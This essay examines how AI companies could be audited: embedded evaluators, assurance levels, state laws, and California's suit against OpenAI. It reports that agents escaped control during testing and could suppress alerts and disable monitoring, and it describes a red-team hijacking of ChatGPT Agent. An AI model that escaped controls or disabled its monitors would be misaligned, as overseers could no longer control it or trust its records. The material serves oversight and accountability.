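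Large accounting firms have long worked for competing companies under confidentiality rules. People sometimes break such rules. KPMG, for example, obtained the PCAOB's inspection plans from people it had hired. Evaluators could face similar temptations, since AI companies are likely to hire people with their skills. A waiting period before an evaluator can join a rival would help, although it would make the work less attractive.

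Companies can protect their secrets from the public without hiding them from an evaluator. If OpenAI shows Apollo a training method and then removes the description from the published report, Apollo can still tell readers whether the method supports Apollo's conclusion. If OpenAI withholds the method from Apollo too, nobody outside the company can judge whether it mattered. Their agreement allows both kinds of secrecy, and lets OpenAI withhold material for technical reasons, for security or to protect its intellectual property. OpenAI has promised not to withhold material merely because it is unfavourable, but Apollo can't easily check that promise for material it has never seen.

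Under managed access at chemical plants, a host that keeps something from inspectors must make every reasonable effort to answer their question another way. A similar duty would suit AI companies. For example, OpenAI could withhold sensitive training code but run an agreed test on it while the assessor watches.

### Private or government inspectors?

All the embedded evaluators named so far work for private organisations. Governments also test AI models, but the tests they had arranged with OpenAI by 2025 were voluntary. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

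CAISI's work is good evidence that government testers can have the necessary skills. In 2025 it received early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer, and found two previously unknown security flaws. Its experts first thought that OpenAI's other defences made the flaws harmless. They then combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the AI agent, and the attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

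Government inspectors could have a legal right of entry, as the NRC's inspectors do at nuclear plants, and would not depend on the company for money or future invitations. A private evaluator that asks for too much may lose access. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, have also questioned the independence of METR, a private evaluator, because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, although METR says it accepts no funding from AI companies or their executives.

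But legal powers did not make the inspectors at Davis-Besse recognise corrosion, or Goldman's examiners press harder. Governments can also weaken their own inspectors. By early 2026 the SEC had replaced most of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget, and some people now doubt the PCAOB's results. Private groups can often hire specialists faster, and one group's mistake matters less if others are examining the same company. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, welcomed embedded evaluators in September but warned against letting a handful of entities control oversight. His warning applies to a few dominant private firms as much as to a single government agency.

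Governments and private evaluators could also divide the work, as the PCAOB and the accounting firms do. A government could guarantee access to AI companies and collect funding from the whole industry, while private evaluators did most of the testing. This would fit Anthropic's preference for pooled or government funding. It would require a law, because a company that could withdraw would keep most of the power it has under a contract.

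## Checking whether an AI company follows its stated safety procedures

Evaluators can learn what a model does by testing it, but not whether the company's staff did what the company promised. Suppose a company promises to test the exact version of a model that it will release, and to release it only with its safety chief's approval. Staff test the model on Tuesday, retrain it on Wednesday and release the new version on Friday without asking anyone. An outsider could test the released model and correctly find it harmless without learning that the company broke both promises. To find that out, the outsider needs to know when staff ran the tests, when they saved the released version and whether there is a record of the approval.

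### Do OpenAI's November assessments check its conduct?

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is largely right that none of OpenAI's four November assessments checks whether the company keeps its own commitments. Apollo, METR and Goodfire will mainly study models and monitoring systems, not staff decisions.

Some of the material could still reveal what staff did. Apollo will receive records of interventions during training, which may show how OpenAI reacted when something went wrong. METR had asked to analyse internal incidents and gave the Hugging Face attack as an example. Such an analysis would have come closer to an audit of staff conduct, because an incident review normally covers who noticed the problem, when, and what they did next.

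Transluce may come closest, because OpenAI plans to show it later how test results affect release decisions. If Transluce learned that OpenAI had released a model despite a failed test, that would be important evidence about the company's conduct. But to call the release a breach, Transluce would have to compare the decision with OpenAI's published safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, and the published scope of its work doesn't include that comparison. An assessor might still find a breach by chance, but can't report that there were none without checking for them.

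### A worked audit of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) is a good test case for what such an audit would involve. The company has revised the policy repeatedly, and version 3.3 took effect on 26 May 2026. This section describes a hypothetical audit of the policy's actual commitments and assumes that the auditor can see whatever a senior employee can see.

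When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every future frontier model "clearly exceeding" that model's capabilities. It published the report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026. The promise covers every such model, so one report does not show that the company kept it. An auditor would take a full list of the company's models with their test scores and work out independently which were more capable than Opus 4.5. The version history of each report would show when staff finished it, which may differ from the date on the cover. Interviews with the writers could reveal whether managers had read the report before making decisions about the model.

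The auditor could wrongly pass the company by starting from the company's own list of models that needed a report. If someone had decided that a model was better than Opus 4.5 but not "clearly" better, it would not be on the list. The auditor should therefore ask who made such decisions and on what evidence.

A second commitment is about which models a report covers. Anthropic says the Risk Reports introduced in Version 3.0 quantify risk across all its deployed models. To check this, the auditor would have to settle whether "deployed" includes models that only employees use, because a model can cause harm before the public has access to it. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that one of the two OpenAI models involved in that attack had not been released.

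The auditor would then compare the models in the report with those in other records, such as the list of models that employees' software can call. The auditor would also check records of computing power, especially invoices from outside suppliers. Suppose the company paid for 100 million chip-hours in a quarter, and the models in the report account for 92 million. If a large training run takes 5 million chip-hours, the other 8 million could have been used to train an unreported model, or they could have gone to failed experiments. The auditor would ask engineers what ran on those chips and check their answers against the logs.

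Matching lists can still mislead auditors if staff run a modified model under the original's name. Brundage and colleagues describe a related mistake, "portfolio blindness", in which auditors examine a company's most visible or best-behaved system and treat it as typical of the rest.

External review is a third commitment. Since version 3.2, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request outside review of a Risk Report and approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. The Trust helps choose Anthropic's directors but has no financial stake in the company. An auditor could check each reviewer's contract against an earlier approval by the Trust, and compare the report the reviewer received with the internal version. Private interviews with trustees and reviewers would help establish whether the Trust had a real choice or approved the only name it received.

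Anthropic could pass this test without any outside review because, according to Anthropic's summary of the rule, the Trust may request one but does not have to. A review can also be thorough without covering the company's conduct. In October 2025 METR published a review of a pilot sabotage report on Claude Opus 4. METR broadly agreed that Anthropic's evidence and reasoning supported the report's conclusion about risk, but it did not audit whether staff had followed the Responsible Scaling Policy.

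Version 3.2 also requires Anthropic to brief the Trust regularly. Calendars and slides can show that the briefings took place, but the briefings may have left out bad news. The auditor could take the most serious incidents from the company's internal records and check whether the next briefing mentioned each one. This check would miss incidents that staff never recorded, so the auditor would also need to ask engineers what went wrong during the period.

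The adequacy of safeguards is the hardest of the five to judge. In October 2024 Anthropic described a non-binding plan for protecting more dangerous models. Employees would need a stated reason, a colleague's approval and a hardware key to get temporary access to a model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run it elsewhere. An auditor can test these controls in much the same way that a financial auditor tests a bank reconciliation. The best starting point is the server's record of who opened the weights, because access that nobody approved won't appear in a sample of approval forms.

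A clean result would show that staff followed the procedure, but the procedure might still fail to stop a thief. To test it, the auditor would have to hire people to attempt a theft and decide which thieves the company should be able to stop. Anthropic changed its own list of such thieves in May 2025, when version 2.2 of its policy excluded sophisticated insiders, and insiders working for a state, from the threats that its security standard at the time had to withstand. An auditor could have correctly reported that Anthropic met this standard even if a skilled spy on its staff could have taken the model.

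The 2024 plan also described four layers of defence against misuse, ranging from vetting some customers to detecting successful attacks afterwards. If each layer misses one attack in ten, only one attack in 10,000 gets past all four when the misses are independent, but one in ten does when the same trick defeats every layer and they all miss the same attacks. Testing each layer separately would give the same results in both cases, so the auditor would have to attack the whole system at once.

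### What companies have disclosed

Anthropic reviewed its own compliance after the first year of its safety policy and reported four shortcomings in October 2024. Staff had finished one set of model evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. They had also replaced the tasks in a test of how well a model works on its own, although the policy could be read as requiring a formal amendment first.

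The other two shortcomings matter more because they affected what the tests could show. Some evaluations left out basic methods of bringing out a model's abilities, such as giving it several attempts and keeping the best. If a model solves a dangerous task in 10% of attempts, it has about a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten, so a single-attempt test would make it look much less capable. In one area, the evaluations were also not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy required, which was meant to allow for a model trained with about six times as much effective computing power.

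Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. A three-day delay probably did no harm, and a company that discloses its failures is easier to trust than one that claims to have none. But Anthropic decided what to look for, how serious each finding was, and how to change the rules afterwards. It extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, saying this would avoid rushed work. That is plausible, but the change also made the deadline easier to meet.

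In the October 2024 version of the policy, Anthropic also promised an outside review, about once a year, of whether it had followed the main procedures. This is close to the check that Mowshowitz found missing at OpenAI, though it would not have covered whether the procedures made models safe. Anthropic's public history of the policy, as updated on 26 May 2026, includes no results from such a review. It also doesn't mention a completed review at the Trust's request, but the Trust had gained the power to request one only four weeks earlier.

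Staff can report suspected breaches. Anthropic introduced an updated policy on these reports internally in February 2026 and published it in March. The update added reporting channels and an informal way to ask whether something might be a breach. The informal route should help because an employee who has seen one odd approval may not be ready to accuse anyone.

Having a channel for reporting breaches does not show that it works. If nobody has used it for a year, there may have been no breaches, or staff may not trust it. An auditor could read the reports, follow what happened to each one, and ask former employees whether they had ever decided against using the channel.

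### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose a scale for how much confidence an audit of an AI company can support. At each higher level, auditors spend more time, see more, and accept fewer claims without checking them.

| Level | Typical time and access | What the auditors can detect | What they still assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; prompts to several versions of a system and some internal information | Obvious gaps between policies and documents; basic failures of safeguards | The company's statements are largely true |
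| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months; internal records, samples of logs, and interviews across departments | Carelessness, selective reporting of good results, and departures from policy in the areas examined | The samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving them |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models and authority to examine any decision | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
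| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Nobody has a completely new method of evasion or an unknown way to break well-studied encryption |

At AAL-1, auditors might ask Anthropic whether the Trust approved a reviewer and accept a written answer. At AAL-2, they would want to see the approval and speak to people in several departments. They would no longer rely mainly on the company's statements, but would still have to assume that the approvals they didn't sample were like the ones they did.

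AAL-3 removes most of that reliance on sampling, because auditors watch training runs and major decisions as they happen and can examine any of the company's activities. They no longer assume the company is honest, except about the monitoring system itself. At AAL-4, they don't take that system on trust either. Several teams work independently, and some attack the verification equipment to see whether someone could cheat it.

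The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most for checking procedures. In the paper's example of an AAL-2 conclusion, the auditors "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment", meaning that the company completed the checks its policy required before that release. Such a finding would establish whether the company followed its procedure, which tests of a finished model leave open, but only for that one release.

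When Brundage and colleagues published the proposal in January 2026, they considered AAL-1 already achievable and expected AAL-2 to become possible by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, given heavy investment. They estimated that an AAL-1 audit would cost very roughly $300,000 to $600,000, and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

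The lead author, Miles Brundage, works for AVERI, an institute that promotes this kind of auditing. Several of his co-authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, Apollo and Transluce, and could gain work if companies adopted the proposal. These ties are a reason for caution about the recommendations, but much less so about the list of assumptions, which sets out the limits of the auditing they propose. The summary's claim that auditors at the highest level can rule out material deception is too strong, since the detailed description acknowledges that no system of verification gives absolute guarantees.

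An assessment may also fit one level by its length and another by its access. Apollo's four months at OpenAI would be long enough for AAL-2, but its interviews and records were limited, so calling the work AAL-2 based on its length would be misleading. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason. Under that rule, a missing approval record would count against the company instead of only narrowing the report.

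### What state laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turned parts of companies' safety policies into legal duties. The law firm Jenner & Block, in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, calls it the first American law to regulate frontier AI developers. The law requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If they change the framework materially, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state and give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns.

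SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a company is following its framework, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law does not require an outside audit. A company must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but it does not have to let them check its approvals. Officials therefore depend heavily on incidents, employees and the company's own reports to learn of a breach.

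OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In 2025, a California legislator introduced AB 1405, a bill to create a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. A register could make it easier to avoid a bad auditor, but registration does not give an auditor the right to enter a company.

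New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the developers.

Illinois's SB 315 goes further by providing for annual audits. These could be the missing check on whether a company follows its framework, if the auditor tests records from the whole year. An auditor who only confirmed that the company had a framework and a person in charge of it would learn very little. Facebook's privacy assessments were also compulsory, and they missed the transfer of data to Cambridge Analytica. An audit's usefulness depends heavily on who chooses the auditor and the records, and on whether staff can speak to the auditor without a manager present.

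### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state claims that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and that its testing created a public nuisance, a legal term for harm to a whole community. The state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves.

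AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the complaint alleges "deficient safety procedures" and misleading statements. OpenAI had assured the public that it tested models under strict controls and constant oversight, but it allegedly ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) adds that Bonta calls the company's safety promises deceptive.

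According to press reports, the complaint alleges that OpenAI's conduct did not match its public assurances. The reports do not mention a breach of a specific rule in the Preparedness Framework, or of the duty under SB 53 to follow it. The state can show that an assurance was misleading by relying on what OpenAI told the public and what its staff were doing, but it would have to identify a rule and show when staff broke it to prove a breach of the framework.

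An assurance can be specific enough to check. If OpenAI promised constant oversight, an auditor could check for periods when no monitor was running and for alerts that nobody answered. The auditor would also need to confirm that the monitoring records were genuine. The Associated Press reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If so, the auditor would need a copy of the records that the agents could not change.

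Other parts of the case concern whether the precautions were adequate. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta's office says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. If that is true, OpenAI's staff could have followed every written step and still been careless, because the steps themselves were inadequate.

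The state also accuses OpenAI of telling the public too little. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint says OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. That is about a third, if both counts are based on the same definition. They may not be, and International Business Times UK points out that the 80 are the company's own reports of lost control, not confirmed cyberattacks. An auditor could determine what share was disclosed by applying one definition to the full incident log.

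Bonta's office served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information, on 30 September. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) also invited anyone with information about such incidents to come forward. According to the complaint, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), OpenAI responded with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. If so, even a state with legal powers had trouble getting records that an internal auditor might expect to see on the first day.

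OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed the attorney general's office several times (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, says the suit appears to single out OpenAI for a problem every major AI company has identified. He also points to the technical and independent reports OpenAI published and to its stronger safeguards. If other companies have the same problem, that weakens the claim that OpenAI was unusually careless, but it does not show whether OpenAI's assurances were true when it gave them. The independent report is useful evidence about the July attack, but its investigators were not there to audit OpenAI's compliance over a longer period.

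The suit could produce better evidence. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery, which lets each side demand documents from the other, might lead to a fuller account of what happened. A judge can enforce such demands, while OpenAI's current assessors rely on agreements with the company. But discovery would cover only matters relevant to the suit, and a settlement could end it early. No court had ruled on any of the allegations when the state filed the suit.

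### Vague promises, changing policies and safety

One objection to compliance audits is that companies' promises are too vague to test. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking its Preparedness Framework, and therefore SB 53, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk, and the group argued that this rating required safeguards OpenAI had not put in place. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident in our compliance".

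An auditor with full access might have learned from earlier drafts, training material and emails whether staff already read the rule that way before the release. An interpretation that first appears after a model has failed the stricter reading deserves less weight. The auditor could also agree on definitions of important terms before each audit and publish them, so that the company could not choose convenient ones later.

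This would not remove the need for judgment. When Anthropic decided in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, it admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. An auditor could confirm that the right people had made the decision and had seen the evidence, but might have no firm basis for judging whether it was right. The auditor should then report that the commitment is too vague to test, not that the company complied. That would give companies that want a clean report a reason to write clearer rules, although they might also drop the difficult ones.

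Companies can also rewrite their policies. Anthropic issued four versions between 24 February and 26 May 2026, so an audit of the first half of the year would have to apply five sets of rules, including the one already in force in January. Version 3.0 dropped the company's earlier pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.1 made clear that Anthropic may still pause if it thinks this appropriate, but an auditor can no longer treat a failure to pause as a breach.

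Some changes to a safety policy are improvements, as when version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy gave the Trust power over the choice of reviewers. An auditor can apply the rule that was in force on each date and list every change, with who approved it and when. Anthropic already makes this easier by publishing marked-up copies of many revisions. If a company relaxed a rule on Monday and released a model on Wednesday that would have violated the old rule, the audit report should show the two dates side by side. Such a report would prevent the company from claiming that it had met the same standard all along, though it would not stop a company from weakening its policy.

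A more serious problem is that a company may comply perfectly with a policy that does not make its models safe. Suppose a safeguard blocks 90% of attacks when it is running, and staff run it on 60% of days. If attacks are spread evenly, it blocks 54% of them overall. An audit that gets staff to run it every day raises that share to 90%. If the safeguard blocks only 5% of attacks when it is running, the same audit raises the share from 3% to 5%. Both compliance and the safeguard's effectiveness are therefore worth checking, and auditors who check only compliance should state in their report that they did not test effectiveness.

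Strict compliance can make safety work worse. Anthropic said that finishing its evaluations three days late had allowed staff to improve them. If so, an auditor who looked only at the deadline would have encouraged weaker tests. It would be better for the auditor to record the delay, ask whether anyone used or released the model in the meantime, and publish the company's reason. A three-day delay is much less worrying before a release than after it, when the public may already be using a model that nobody has finished testing.
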